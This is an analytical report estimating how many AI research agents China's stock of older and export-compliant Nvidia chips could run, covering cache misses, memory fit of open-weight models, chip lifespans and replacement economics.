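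Based on LMSYS's figures, this request would take an estimated 2.5 chip-seconds on H20s running V4-Pro. Each chip processes roughly 1,000 input tokens per second and, with 16 long streams, generates about 460 output tokens per second. The new input therefore takes 1.6 chip-seconds and the output takes 0.85. Without caching, the same request would take about 225 chip-seconds, or roughly 90 times as long. Even with caching, the H20 spends nearly twice as long processing input as generating output.

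The saving is fragile. If the cached history is gone, the server has to read everything again. In one set of Claude Code and Codex sessions (Codex is OpenAI's coding agent), this happened in 3.4 to 9.6% of steps, according to Vaughan (2026). Applying those rates to the example gives:

| Requests that miss the cache | Average chip-seconds per request | Output tokens/s per chip |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 159 |
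| 3.4% | 10 | 39 |
| 9.6% | 24 | 16 |
| All | 225 | 1.7 |

Even at the lower rate, the few requests that miss the cache take more chip time than all the others together. The table probably overstates the effect somewhat, because its example comes from late in a session, when a miss requires the most rereading.

Hit rates in tests under heavy load also fall short of 99%. In *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) ran V4-Pro on a B300 server with 384 agents at once and found 91% of the input already stored in the chips' own memory and another 1.4% in the server's ordinary memory. On B200s with 196 agents, the shares were 73% and nearly 20%. If an H20 server also had to process 8% of its input anew, each chip would write about 21 tokens per second in the example above. An operator could raise the hit rate by running fewer agents per server, but would lose some of the benefit of large batches.

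Research agents may miss the cache more often than coding agents, because they sometimes wait hours for an experiment. Vaughan reports that in the Copilot data, only about 45% of the input to the first call after a user's new message is in the cache, perhaps because many caches expire while the user is away. Agents also lose their cache when they summarize their history to stay within the context limit, since the summary is new text. But a research agent that reasons at length would write more for each token it reads, which suits the H20 better.

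When the H20 runs agents on a model like V4-Pro, a realistic *r* is between 20 and 160 tokens per second. The 460 to 700 tokens per second in the decode tests apply only if other chips process the input.

Two benchmarks of agent traffic on Hopper chips also give low numbers. *AA-AgentPerf and the Infrastructure Bottleneck* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that H200s could run 2,594 agents per megawatt at one of the speed targets in AA-AgentPerf, a benchmark that replays recorded coding tasks. An H200 draws 0.7 kilowatts by itself and perhaps twice that with its share of the server and cooling, so this is about two to four agents per chip.

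SemiAnalysis ran Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 model on AgentX with streams at 71 tokens per second, and measured 6,053 tokens per second on an H100 and 57,140 on a B300. These totals include cached input, so output is only a small fraction of them. The B300 is more than nine times as fast with only 2.4 times the bandwidth, probably partly because it has more memory for cached histories. Quilici and colleagues found the H200 competitive on cost when running V4-Pro with few agents, but it did poorly with many agents at once, which they attribute to a lack of memory.

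### Giving each chip the work it suits

Most large operators already run prefill (reading the input) and decode (writing the output) on separate chips. For R1, Ant Group uses equal numbers of H20s for the two. For V4-Pro, it uses H20s with 96 GB of memory for prefill and the 141 GB version for decode, because only the decode chips have to hold every active agent's cache for long.

The reading chips have to send the finished cache to the writing chips, but this takes little time. Zhang and colleagues describe an H20 server whose network links can carry 200 GB/s. At full speed, those links would transfer DeepSeek-V3.1's 7 GB cache for 100,000 tokens in about 0.04 seconds, while eight H20s would take at least 24 seconds to compute it.

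Separating the phases also lets an owner use a different chip for each, but how much this helps depends on the model. With R1, the H800 in DeepSeek's test was 3.8 times as fast as Ant Group's H20 at reading and 3.4 times as fast at writing. The H800's advantage is almost the same in both phases, so it hardly matters which chip does which. With a model such as Qwen3, the H20 should write about as fast as an H800 in long contexts, so it makes sense to use H20s for writing and other chips for reading.

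China has enough other chips for this to matter. Its 116,000 H800s could read input as fast as 440,000 H20s at the measured ratio, or 780,000 at the theoretical one. An A100 calculating in 16 bits is about as fast as an H20 calculating in 8, so the 319,000 A100s and A800s could replace roughly another 340,000 H20s. But the two kinds of chip can only share the work if one owner has both in the same data centre, or close enough together to move caches quickly.

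ByteDance's MegaScale-Infer, described in 2025, goes further by dividing the model itself. Some chips run attention and others run the experts, passing tokens back and forth for every layer. While the experts process one batch, the attention chips work on another, so neither group sits idle. Several attention chips can feed the same experts, so each expert processes more tokens each time its weights are fetched. ByteDance reported up to 1.9 times the output per chip of earlier systems. It also tried running attention on H20s and the experts on L40S cards, which have fast arithmetic but slow memory. The constant exchange between the groups requires a fast network, whereas separating prefill from decode requires only one transfer per request.

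Alibaba's Aegaeon, also from 2025, reduces the time chips sit idle. A cloud company that offers many models has to keep the rarely used ones ready, and their chips are idle most of the time. Aegaeon lets several models share a chip and can switch between them after any token, without waiting for a long answer to finish. In a trial in Alibaba's model marketplace, it reduced the number of H20s needed from 1,192 to 213. Research agents that all use one busy model would not benefit directly from this sharing, but the 979 freed chips could run more agents.

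## Can older chips hold a frontier-size model?

Eight A100s, A800s or H800s together have 640 GB of memory, too little for DeepSeek-V3.1 at one byte per weight. No single server in the legacy stock can hold Kimi K3, a 2026 model four times the size of V3.1. Owners can still run such models by linking two or three servers or, in V3.1's case, by storing the weights in fewer bits. But the memory left after loading the weights limits how many agents can work at once.

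### What fits in one server

The leading American companies do not publish the sizes of their models, so this section uses open-weight models for comparison. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion weights, was the largest open-weight model when it came out, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights and uses 104 billion of them per token, according to the company's *Kimi K3*.

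K3 also performs close to the frontier, at least in Moonshot's own tests. On MLS-Bench-Lite, which tests whether agents can invent machine-learning methods, K3 scored 48.3, against 49.9 for Claude Fable 5 and 46.2 for GPT-5.6 Sol. *Kimi-K3-W4AFP8*, which describes a version of K3 that the AI infrastructure company VESSL converted for Hopper chips, reproduces the scores.

Both K3 and V4-Pro store their experts in 4 bits. In K3's format, every 32 weights also share an 8-bit scale factor, which brings the average to 4.25 bits. The layer dimensions in SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* imply that about 2.72 trillion of K3's weights belong to experts, which makes 1,446 GB. The other 56 billion or so add about 110 GB at 16 bits each. Similar estimates for other models give these figures for the memory left in one server after loading the weights:

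| Model | Weights (GB) | A100, A800 or H800 server (640 GB) | H20 server (768 GB) | H20-3e server (1,128 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (284 billion weights) | 155 | 485 | 613 | 973 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (552 billion) | 552 | 88 | 216 | 576 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (1 trillion) | 590 | 50 | 178 | 538 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion) | 671 | does not fit | 97 | 457 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (1.6 trillion) | 870 | does not fit | does not fit | 258 |
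| Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion) | 1,560 | does not fit | does not fit | does not fit |

The table shows V4-Flash, V4-Pro and the two Kimi models in the formats their developers released. It assumes 8 bits for V3.1 and V4.1-Flash. If V4.1-Flash stores its experts in 4 bits, as V4 does, it needs only about 300 GB.

V4.1-Flash also has 196 billion parameters in lookup tables, which can stay in the server's ordinary memory. The input text alone determines which entries the model uses, so the server can fetch them in advance. The sizes in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* imply that this takes only about 12 kilobytes per token. Experts are much harder to move out of the chips' memory because the model usually selects them layer by layer as it runs, and each one takes up many megabytes.

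### Room for the agents

An agent with 100,000 tokens of context needs about 7 GB of KV cache on DeepSeek-V3.1. *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* reports that Kimi K2 needs the same amount per token at equal precision. An A800 server can hold Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-weight model, but has room for only about seven such agents.

Meng and Pan measured how much context fits in practice by running V3.1 on eight H20-3e chips. Each chip had about 57 GB left after its share of the weights, and the researchers used up to 47.5 GB of that for cache. They split every stream across all eight chips and copied the cache to each, which left room for about 676,000 tokens in total. That is enough for 40 streams of 16,000 tokens, but only six agents with 100,000 tokens each.

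Memory bandwidth would allow more agents than memory capacity does. If each agent has to write 20 tokens per second, a step can take up to 50 milliseconds. Reading all the weights takes at most 17.5 milliseconds, and reading each agent's cache takes another 1.5. Bandwidth would therefore allow about 22 agents, three times as many as fit in memory.

If each chip handles its own streams instead, the server stores each cache only once and has room for more than 50 agents. But one chip must then do all the attention arithmetic for a stream, which takes an H20-3e about 11.5 milliseconds per token at this context length. Each chip can serve between two and three agents at 20 tokens per second, or again about 22 per server. The remaining memory can hold the caches of agents that are waiting for a tool or an experiment.

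Newer models need far less cache. DeepSeek's figures imply about 0.5 GB per 100,000 tokens for V4-Pro, 0.36 GB for V4-Flash and 0.09 GB for V4.1-Flash. Kimi K3 keeps a growing cache in only 24 of its 93 layers and a fixed-size summary in the others, for a total of about 1.6 GB if the cache is stored in 8 bits. An A800 server running V4.1-Flash could hold nearly 1,000 contexts of 100,000 tokens in the 88 GB it has left, far more than it could generate text for simultaneously at a useful speed.

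A small cache is also easy to store outside the chips. DeepSeek saves the growing part of V4.1-Flash's cache on solid-state drives for at least 72 hours. A research agent could therefore wait two days for an experiment without occupying any accelerator memory, and the server would recompute only a short stretch of recent text when the agent resumed.

### Storing weights in fewer bits

Older chips can store weights in fewer bits than they use for calculation. Just before the multiplication, the software expands the weights to 16 bits on an A100 or 8 bits on a Hopper chip.

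How many A100 servers an owner needs for V3.1 depends on the precision of its weights. In 16 bits, the weights take up 1,342 GB and need three servers. In 8 bits, they need two. In 4 bits, they take up about 365 GB and fit on one, with 275 GB to spare.

Expanding the weights takes some extra computation. Fetching fewer bytes helps most when a chip serves few streams, and does little or nothing for prefill and very large batches, which are limited by arithmetic. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Thinking* claims that 4-bit weights double the model's speed in "low-latency mode" with no loss of quality. Newer chips don't necessarily benefit more. *DeepSeek-V4* notes that multiplying 4-bit weights by 8-bit inputs, as V4 does, is no faster on existing hardware than multiplying two 8-bit numbers.

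Speed also depends on how the software converts the weights. VESSL ran K3 on 16 H200s, first in Moonshot's 4-bit floating-point format and then with the experts converted to 4-bit integers and the calculations done in 8 bits. Output rose from 278 to 327 tokens per second, and the wait for the first token fell by a third. That wait depends mostly on prefill, so the original version was probably expanding weights to 16 bits, which halves the chips' arithmetic speed. The test was small, with only eight requests at a time.

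The conversion did little measurable harm. K3's score fell from 93.5 to 92.9 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 58.7 to 56.9 on SciCode, a test of scientific programming. Both changes are well within the margin of error. Nvidia reports a similar result for V4-Pro, which scored 89.5 on GPQA Diamond in 8 bits and 89.3 in a 4-bit format.

The developers of these models had already trained them to tolerate rounding to 4 bits. V3.1 did not get that training, so it might lose more. Short tests also can't show whether small errors build up over a long task. Moonshot says that Kimi K2 Thinking stays on task for 200 to 300 tool calls in a row with 4-bit weights. This is encouraging, but it is the developer's own claim.

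The KV cache can be compressed in the same way. V4.1-Flash stores most of its cache in 4 bits and expands it before use, so this works on chips without 4-bit arithmetic. DeepSeek kept the cache for the most recent tokens in 8 bits because that part was more sensitive to rounding.

### Spreading a model over several servers

Several servers can share a model if each holds a block of consecutive layers. The servers then exchange very little data, about 14 kilobytes per token at each boundary in a model with V3.1's dimensions. But each token has to pass through them in turn, so the servers need several batches in progress to stay busy, and no single agent gets faster.

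The alternative is to distribute the experts, so that every server works on every layer. This puts much more traffic on the links. In V3.1, each token has a vector of 7,168 numbers, which the server sends to eight experts at one byte per number. The results come back at two bytes per number. With 58 layers that contain experts, the traffic per written token is:

*8 × 7,168 × (1 + 2) × 58 ≈ 10 million bytes*

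With 32 streams per chip, as in Ant Group's service, each chip sends and receives about 320 megabytes per step. Inside a server, an A800 or H800 can send 200 GB/s each way and an H20 can send 450 GB/s. The transfer takes 1.6 milliseconds on the slower link and 0.7 milliseconds on the faster one. At 21 tokens per second, a step lasts 48 milliseconds, so the reduced links of the A800 and H800 add little to the time per step.

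The network between servers is a bigger obstacle. Ant Group's H20 servers have about 25 GB/s of network bandwidth per chip. If two servers share the experts, about half of the traffic crosses the network, which takes 6.4 milliseconds. Good software can hide that time by computing while data is in transit. But at about 240 streams per chip, the transfers would take the entire 48 milliseconds, and network bandwidth would limit decoding speed.

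*DeepSeek-V4* gives a general rule for V4-Pro: each GB/s of link speed can keep up with 6.1 trillion operations per second. Dividing a chip's peak speed by this number gives the link speed it needs when its arithmetic units are fully busy:

| Chip | Peak speed (trillion operations/s) | Link speed needed (GB/s each way) | Link speed inside a server (GB/s each way) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800, in 16 bits | 312 | 51 | 200 |
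| H20, in 8 bits | 296 | 48 | 450 |
| H800, in 8 bits | 1,979 | 322 | 200 |
| H100, in 8 bits | 1,979 | 322 | 450 |

Nvidia's cut to the H800's link speed limits the chip only in prefill or with very large batches. The H20 has about nine times the link speed it needs for this work. Weaker chips lose a smaller share of their arithmetic speed when a model has to span many servers. If all the traffic goes over a 25 GB/s network, an H20 or A800 can still use about half, while an H800 can use only 8%.

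Newer hardware avoids much of this problem by putting more chips on fast links. Blackwell systems can join 72 chips this way, while Nvidia now supports only eight for Hopper. Based on conversations with industry experts, IFP estimates that this makes H200s 2.5 to 5 times less cost-effective than Blackwells for large MoE models at normal commercial speeds. It puts those speeds at 70 to over 200 tokens per second for each user. At low speeds the disadvantage largely disappears, so older servers are better suited to research agents that can work at 20 tokens per second than to chatbots whose users expect fast replies.

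### Cards without HBM or fast links

The RTX Pro 5500 is the graphics-memory card that Chinese companies have ordered in the millions. Eight of them have too little memory to run V3.1 in 8 bits, but they could hold V4.1-Flash with about 120 GB left for caches.

Speed is the greater problem. Each card reads memory at about 1.4 TB/s, so eight cards need 49 milliseconds to read all of V4.1-Flash's 8-bit weights. If the batch is large enough to use nearly every expert, each agent would get at most 20 tokens per second, before counting the time for attention or communication. V4-Flash's weights fit on four cards with 181 GB to spare and take 28 milliseconds to read, which allows up to 36 tokens per second.

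Cards of this type usually exchange data through the server's standard expansion slots, at about 64 GB/s in each direction. The 320-megabyte transfer from the V3.1 example would take 5 milliseconds at that speed. This is tolerable, but splitting every layer across the cards would also add many small exchanges, each with its own delay. These cards are better suited to models that fit on a few of them.

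### The smallest useful group

This table shows roughly how many chips it takes to hold each model with useful room for agents. The figures in brackets are the number of 100,000-token contexts that would fit if the group stored each cache once and needed no other working space:

| Model | A100, A800 or H800 | H20 | H20-3e |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 4 (460) | 2 (100) | 2 (350) |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 8 (990) | 8 (2,400) | 8 (6,500) |
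| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 16 (87) | 16 (120) | 8 (65) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 16 (800) | 16 (1,300) | 8 (500) |
| Kimi K3 | 24 (220) | 24 (460) | 16 (430) |

The smallest group of chips that can hold a model is rarely the most efficient, because a larger group can collect more tokens for each expert. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for K3, according to SemiAnalysis, and *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* puts DeepSeek's decode groups for V3 at 320 chips. K3's 896 experts also divide evenly among 32 chips but not 24.

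Even so, few holdings large enough to matter for a national total are too small to run these models. A grey-market order of 200 to 300 chips could form eight to twelve groups for K3, or three or four of the size Moonshot recommends, if the servers share a fast network. Someone with a single A100 server, or with several servers in different buildings, cannot run V4-Pro or K3. The same model takes twice as many chips on old A100s with 40 GB of memory as on the 80 GB version.

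A single server can run V4-Flash, V4.1-Flash or a 4-bit Kimi K2. AllThings.How's *Kimi K2.6* describes a later model of the same size that also comes in a 4-bit version. One 80 GB chip could run a model like Qwen3-32B, a 2025 model that takes 32 GB of memory at 8-bit precision and leaves room for about three contexts of 100,000 tokens.

Smaller models save memory but may need to decode more tokens to do the same work. DeepSeek says the smaller V4-Flash reasons about as well as V4-Pro when it can think for longer, but does slightly worse on the most complex agent tasks.

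*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that V4.1-Flash matches leading closed models on standard tests of coding agents but still trails much larger models on scientific agent tasks that require expert knowledge. If the same pattern holds for AI research, a single old server could run capable coding agents, but they would need more help than larger models would in deciding which experiments are worth doing.

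## How long do older chips stay worth running?

An owner stops using an AI chip when it breaks, when new software no longer runs on it, or when a newer chip could do more with the same electricity and rack space. Second-hand prices suggest that many chips become uneconomic long before they break. Nvidia's V100, the flagship before the A100, sold for $60 in March 2026, according to *DumpsterCluster* (2026). The paper describes serving a model with 70 billion weights on V100s, but hardly anyone with a modern data centre wants them.

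### How often chips break

Epoch AI assumes a chip probably lasts between three and six years. In late 2026, China's H20s were all under three years old, its H800s were three to four, and most of its A100s were four to six. If chips lasted only three years, most of the older chips would already be worn out, but none of the H20s would be.

Some estimates of chip life are too pessimistic. *GATE* (2025), Epoch's model of how AI automation might affect the economy, assumes 30% of the compute stock wears out each year. It bases this on Titan, an American supercomputer whose 18,688 GPUs lasted an average of 2.8 years before failing. At that rate, Titan would have had about 39,000 GPU failures in its nearly seven years. But *SSH-Net* (2026), which analyses the same machine, reports just over 30,000 GPUs in its records, which implies that operators replaced about 9% a year. The 2.8-year average may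 cover only the GPUs that failed.

Newer chips seem to do better. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a Meta training run on about 32,000 GPUs. The chips themselves caused about a third of these, most often through faults in their high-bandwidth memory. With eight chips per server, that is one chip-caused interruption a year for every 30 chips, or an annual rate of 3.3%. The same calculation for Meta's earlier Llama 3 run, based on *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives about 10%. Permanent losses were probably lower, since a chip that causes an interruption often works again after a reset.

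There is no clear sign that A100s break more often than H100s. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) found 6.5 failures per 1,000 servers per day in one of Meta's A100 clusters and 2.3 in another, perhaps because the first had heavier workloads. Direct comparisons of the two chips conflict. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a finding that H100s have memory errors 3.2 times as often as A100s, while *TrainMover* (2024) cites another that H100s run twice as long as A100s before failing.

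The A100's memory has held up well. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025), Cui, Ranjan and colleagues tracked 848 A100s and related A40s at the University of Illinois for 855 days. Only six had a memory error too large for the chip to correct automatically, mostly during initial testing. These chips can also replace a faulty row of memory with a spare one. The average server was available 99.5% of the time.

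If owners never repaired or replaced anything, these loss rates would leave the following shares of China's chips working in late 2026:

| Annual losses | H20 (about 2 years old) | H800 (about 3.5 years) | A100 (about 5 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3%, as in Meta's recent run | 94% | 90% | 86% |
| 9%, as on Titan | 83% | 72% | 62% |
| *GATE*'s assumption | 55% | 35% | 22% |

At losses of 3 to 9% a year, the stock would keep roughly 80 to 93% of its memory bandwidth, because most of that bandwidth comes from the young H20s. This assumes that failure rates don't rise with age, but there is little published data on A100s older than four years. Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, is an encouraging case. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) reports that its operators run GPUs hard for five to six years and then use them for lighter work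 for several more.

Repairs could matter more than the chips' durability. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM's AI clusters had hardware failure rates of 2 to 5% per month, and that many failures needed a repair by the vendor. Without repairs, a fleet with those rates would shrink by between a fifth and nearly half in a year. Smuggled chips are the most exposed to such losses because they come without Nvidia's support.

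Breakdowns also disrupt research agents less than training. On Meta's A100 clusters, a job on 1,024 chips ran for an average of 7.9 hours before a failure, while a job on eight chips ran for 47.7 days. So an owner of unreliable chips can still run agents on small groups of them, as long as the agents save their work.

### When software moves on

Software support usually ends gradually. Nvidia dropped the V100's generation from CUDA, its programming toolkit, in August 2025, about eight years after the chip's launch. If Nvidia supports the A100 for as long, that support will end around 2028. Owners can keep using older versions of the toolkit after that, but new AI models often need new software.

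The more immediate problem for the A100 is that developers write their fastest programs for newer chips. vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, still supported the A100 in 2025. But DeepSeek wrote FlashMLA, the attention program it published that year, for Hopper chips, and the A100 has no FP8 arithmetic. So an A100 can run many new models, but someone may have to adapt the software first, and the adapted software may waste much of the chip's bandwidth.

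The H20 is less likely to lose software support because it is a Hopper chip. Programs written for the millions of H100s and H200s also run on it, so developers have a reason to support its architecture for as long as those chips remain in use. Chinese companies with large H20 fleets, such as Ant Group and Tencent, also write their own software.

### Work per watt

A chip that works and has good software may still be a poor use of electricity. These figures divide each chip's peak specifications by its rated power:

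| Chip | Memory bandwidth (GB/s per watt) | 8-bit speed (trillion operations/s per watt) |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| H800 | 4.8 | 2.8 |
| H20 | 10.0 | 0.7 |
| B200 | 8.0 | 4.5 |

Per watt, the H20 has the most memory bandwidth of the four chips but does the least arithmetic, a sixth as much as the B200. The A100 has slightly more bandwidth per watt than the newer H800 but does much less arithmetic.

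The H20's lead over the B200 in memory bandwidth per watt disappears when we count the power used by the rest of the server. Nvidia rates its eight-chip servers at up to 6.5 kilowatts with A100s, 10.2 with H100s and 14.3 with B200s. An H100 server refitted with H20s would need about 7.8 kilowatts. The H20 then gets 4.1 GB/s per watt and the B200 gets 4.5, while the A100 and H800 get about 2.5 each.

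The H20's energy efficiency depends on the model. Based on output figures for DeepSeek's R1 from Ant Group and DeepSeek, and the same server power, an H20 generates about half as many tokens per unit of energy as an H800. With Qwen3 and contexts of 32,000 tokens, it should in theory generate about a third more than an H800.

Electricity is cheap compared with what these chips can earn. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for an H20 and its share of the server and cooling costs about 11 cents an hour, while StepFun assumed a rental price of 80 cents an hour. An owner therefore has little reason to switch the chip off unless they need the power for another one.

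### What older chips cost

H100 rental prices were lower in 2026 than in 2025, but rose during the year. *CEO-DC* (2025), a paper on data-centre emissions, uses a cloud price of $2.65 an hour. In a March 2026 interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel said he had seen AI companies pay up to $2.40 an hour on two- to three-year contracts. He estimated that an H100 cost its owner $1.40 an hour over five years, including the data centre. Spot prices for AI compute later rose to more than 40% above their February low, according to *why compute might get 10x more expensive* by Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who conducted the interview. His figures imply a spot price of about $1.90 an hour for an H100.

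Rental prices for A100s are harder to find. StepFun assumed 75 cents an hour in 2025 for the closely related A800. A used A100 with 40 GB of memory sold for $1,900 in March 2026, 84% below its launch price, according to *DumpsterCluster*. Rented at 75 cents an hour, it would earn that back in less than four months, before the cost of power and a server. The low price suggests that buyers have trouble finding a place to run the card or customers to rent it.

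H200 servers in China, whose price tripled in a year, cost about $112,000 per chip, more than four times Nvidia's average price for Hopper chips. Servers with smuggled Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan ($3 million), according to CNA.

Notebookcheck, citing DigiTimes, reported in 2025 that Chinese companies also buy refurbished A100 and H100 boards for inference. Many preferred a used H100 to a new H20, despite some worries about reliability. The report gives no prices, but it shows that chips American owners might retire still had buyers in China.

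### Who should retire a chip

The case for retiring a chip is strongest when its owner has limited power but can buy as many new chips as needed. Suppose an American company has one megawatt, enough for about 710 H100s with their servers and cooling. At $1.90 an hour each, the H100s bring in $11.9 million a year. The same megawatt could run about 500 Blackwells. Dwarkesh Patel's figures imply a spot price of about $5.60 an hour for each Blackwell, or $24.5 million a year in total. At $50,000 each, spread over five years, the Blackwells would cost $5 million a year. Replacing the H100s would raise annual income by about $7.6 million after the cost of the new chips.

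Real owners face obstacles that this example leaves out. Most Blackwells come in racks that need liquid cooling, which many older buildings lack. New chips are also in short supply. Dylan Patel said in March that providers had sold all the Blackwell capacity coming online that quarter. He thought that if buyers could get unlimited new chips, an H100 would rent for about $1 an hour in 2026 and 70 cents in 2027. Because supply is limited, an H100's price depends instead on what it can produce, and better models have made it more productive. He argues that an H100 is worth more now than three years ago.

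This disagreement also affects company accounts. The investor Michael Burry thinks AI chips have an economic life of three years or less. In 2025, Alphabet and CoreWeave spread the cost of their servers over six years and Meta over five and a half. Amazon had cut the period for some of its servers from six years to five because AI technology was changing fast. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) points out that owners can extend a chip's life by moving it to less demanding work.

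A Chinese owner who can't buy Blackwells legally could replace an H20 with a smuggled one. If a smuggled Blackwell server holds eight chips, each chip costs about $375,000, or $75,000 a year over five years, but would earn only about $49,000 a year at world spot prices. Replacing a working H20 would therefore lose money unless compute was worth far more in China than elsewhere. If no new chip is available at any price, removing the H20 would leave its rack space empty.

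Power supply could change that decision, but it is probably less of a constraint in China. The country added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, mostly solar and wind. Running its entire legal stock of older and export-compliant Nvidia chips takes about 1.9 gigawatts, not counting cooling. A data centre may still lack a large enough grid connection, and its owner would have to choose between old chips and any new ones.

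Even then, the benefit of replacing H20s depends on the work. With 1.9 gigawatts, China could instead run about a million B200s. They would have more than five times the stock's arithmetic speed but only about a fifth more memory bandwidth, so they would add little for work limited by bandwidth.

### If one chip could do a researcher's work

Dwarkesh Patel argues that compute could become much more expensive as AI improves. He calculates that if one H100 could do the work of a human software engineer, it should rent for over $250,000 a year, 15 times the current spot price. The same reasoning would apply to a chip that could do the work of an AI researcher. At such prices, almost any chip that could run a capable model would be worth keeping, however old.

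His argument depends on supply growing slowly. He estimates that the AI companies' compute triples each year, through better chip technology (1.4 times), new factories (1.2 times) and AI's growing share of advanced chip production (1.8 times). The growth from AI's rising share will soon run out, because AI chips will take up most advanced chip production by the end of 2027. He acknowledges that past predictions of lasting scarcity have often been wrong.

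Several readers of Patel's essay objected that a chip's rent need not match the value of its work. If many companies offer AI engineers, competition pushes their price down towards the cost of running them. One reader compared this to Bitcoin mining, where new machines reduce the earnings of existing ones until the income barely covers electricity and equipment. If something remains scarce, whoever controls it collects the extra profit. That could be the owners of existing chips, chip manufacturers or electricity suppliers.

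If power is the scarce input, owners of newer chips can pay more for each megawatt. Dylan Patel says in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* that the newest chips do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation. Higher compute prices increase old chips' disadvantage. In the one-megawatt example, a tenfold rise in rents would increase the income gap between Blackwells and H100s from $12.6 million to $126 million a year. The H100s would be very profitable, but replacing them would be even more profitable unless the price of new chips rose by a similar amount.

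This reply is strongest in the United States, where new chips are arriving in large numbers. Dylan Patel expects the world to add 30 gigawatts of AI capacity in 2026 and 50 in 2027, with China getting less than 10% of the new compute. If prices rose as Dwarkesh Patel predicts, American owners short of power might scrap their A100s while Chinese owners kept theirs running. China's H20s would be at risk of being scrapped only if data centres there couldn't get enough electricity to run them alongside better chips. Even then, Beijing would have to allow large imports of those chips, or Chinese companies would have to make enough chips that did more work per watt.

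## How many AI researchers could the stock run?

China's 1.9 million older and export-compliant Nvidia chips could run roughly 1.6 million copies of a research agent at once, if the agent ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the owners gave it a fifth of the chips' capacity. Weighting the H20 by arithmetic speed lowers the estimate to 0.9 million, and weighting it by memory bandwidth raises it to 4.4 million. How the owners use their chips and how much text the agents have to reread can change the estimate even more.

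### A reference case

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a convenient reference model because anyone can download it and engineers have published its speed on H20s with long inputs. The other assumptions are:

- Each copy has a context of 128,000 tokens. Each time it calls the model, it adds 1,600 new tokens of input and writes 400.
- 3.4% of calls miss the cache, the lower of the two rates that Vaughan reports for coding agents.
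- A copy writes 30 tokens per second and spends half its time writing, so it averages 15 tokens per second.
- 80% of the chips are usable. Customers take half of their time, and the agents' experiments take half of what remains.

In the formula for copies, *u* is therefore 0.8, *f* is 0.25 and *s* is 15. The average of 15 tokens per second is close to what agents have used on real AI research tasks. Milkweed's *Compute as People* quotes figures for RE-Bench, a set of such tasks, where agents wrote about 499,000 tokens per eight-hour run, or about 17 tokens per second.

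An H20 reads about 1,000 new tokens per second with V4-Pro, and writes about 488 per second when it serves 16 streams of this length. An average call therefore takes:

*1,600 / 1,000 + 400 / 488 + 0.034 × 128,000 / 1,000 ≈ 6.8 chip-seconds*

The three terms are the time for new input, for output, and for rereading lost histories. An agent writes 400 tokens in 6.8 chip-seconds, so *r* is about 60 tokens per second. That is enough for four copies on each H20 that runs agents full time.

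The RE-Bench figures give a rough check. The agents also read 29 million tokens per eight-hour run. If the server cached nothing, reading and writing would keep one H20 busy for slightly more than eight hours, so each chip could run about one copy. If 90% of the input came from the cache, each chip could run seven.

AA-AgentPerf, the benchmark of recorded coding tasks, measured only two to four agents per H200, while four copies per H20 implies about eleven on a chip as fast as the H800. If the benchmark is a better guide to research agents, the whole stock would run only 0.3 to 0.6 million copies. The benchmark may have set a higher speed target for its agents, which would explain some of the difference.

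### Three weights for the H20

The estimate also needs speeds for the other chips. With R1, the H20's measured writing speed was 36% of the H800's in live service, and its reading speed was 26 to 51%, depending on the DeepSeek figure used. Using 36% for both speeds gives eleven copies per H800.

The weight of 0.25 for the A100 and A800 is a guess. The theoretical value for DeepSeek-V3 is about 0.17. The H20 performed twice as well as theory predicted, but the A100 has poorer software for new models. Leaving out both chips would lower the total by only 11%.

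The H20s contribute:

*1,495,000 × 0.8 × 0.25 × 60 / 15 ≈ 1.2 million copies*

The H800s add 260,000 and the A100s and A800s 180,000. Changing only the H20's weight gives:

| How the H20 is weighted | Speed relative to an H800 | Copies per H20 on full-time agent work | Copies per 1,000 chips in the stock | Copies, whole stock (million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit arithmetic speed | 0.15 | 1.7 | 480 | 0.9 |
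| Measured throughput | 0.36 | 4.0 | 840 | 1.6 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.19 | 13.3 | 2,300 | 4.4 |

The last two columns account for the usable share and the time that goes to customers and experiments. On these figures, measuring the stock in H100e understates its workforce by a little over 40%, while measuring it by bandwidth overstates the workforce by a factor of 2.7.

Bandwidth is such a poor guide to how many copies a chip can run because agents use most of the chips' time for reading. In the reference case, reading new input and rereading lost histories takes almost 90% of the time. If an H20 could write instantly, it would run only 14% more copies. Even if the server never lost a history, instant writing would add only about 50%. A model that suits the H20's memory better than DeepSeek's therefore helps research agents less than its writing speed suggests, unless the owner has other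 chips to do the reading.

### What moves the answer

This table shows how many copies the whole stock could run, in millions, when we change one assumption at a time. The reference result is 1.6 million.

| Assumption | Reference value | Fewer copies | More copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context length (tokens) | 128,000 | 1 million: 0.2 | 32,000: 3.2 |
| Customers' share of usable time | 50% | 90%: 0.3 | 10%: 2.9 |
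| Calls that lose the cached history | 3.4% | 9.6%: 0.7 | none: 4.6 |
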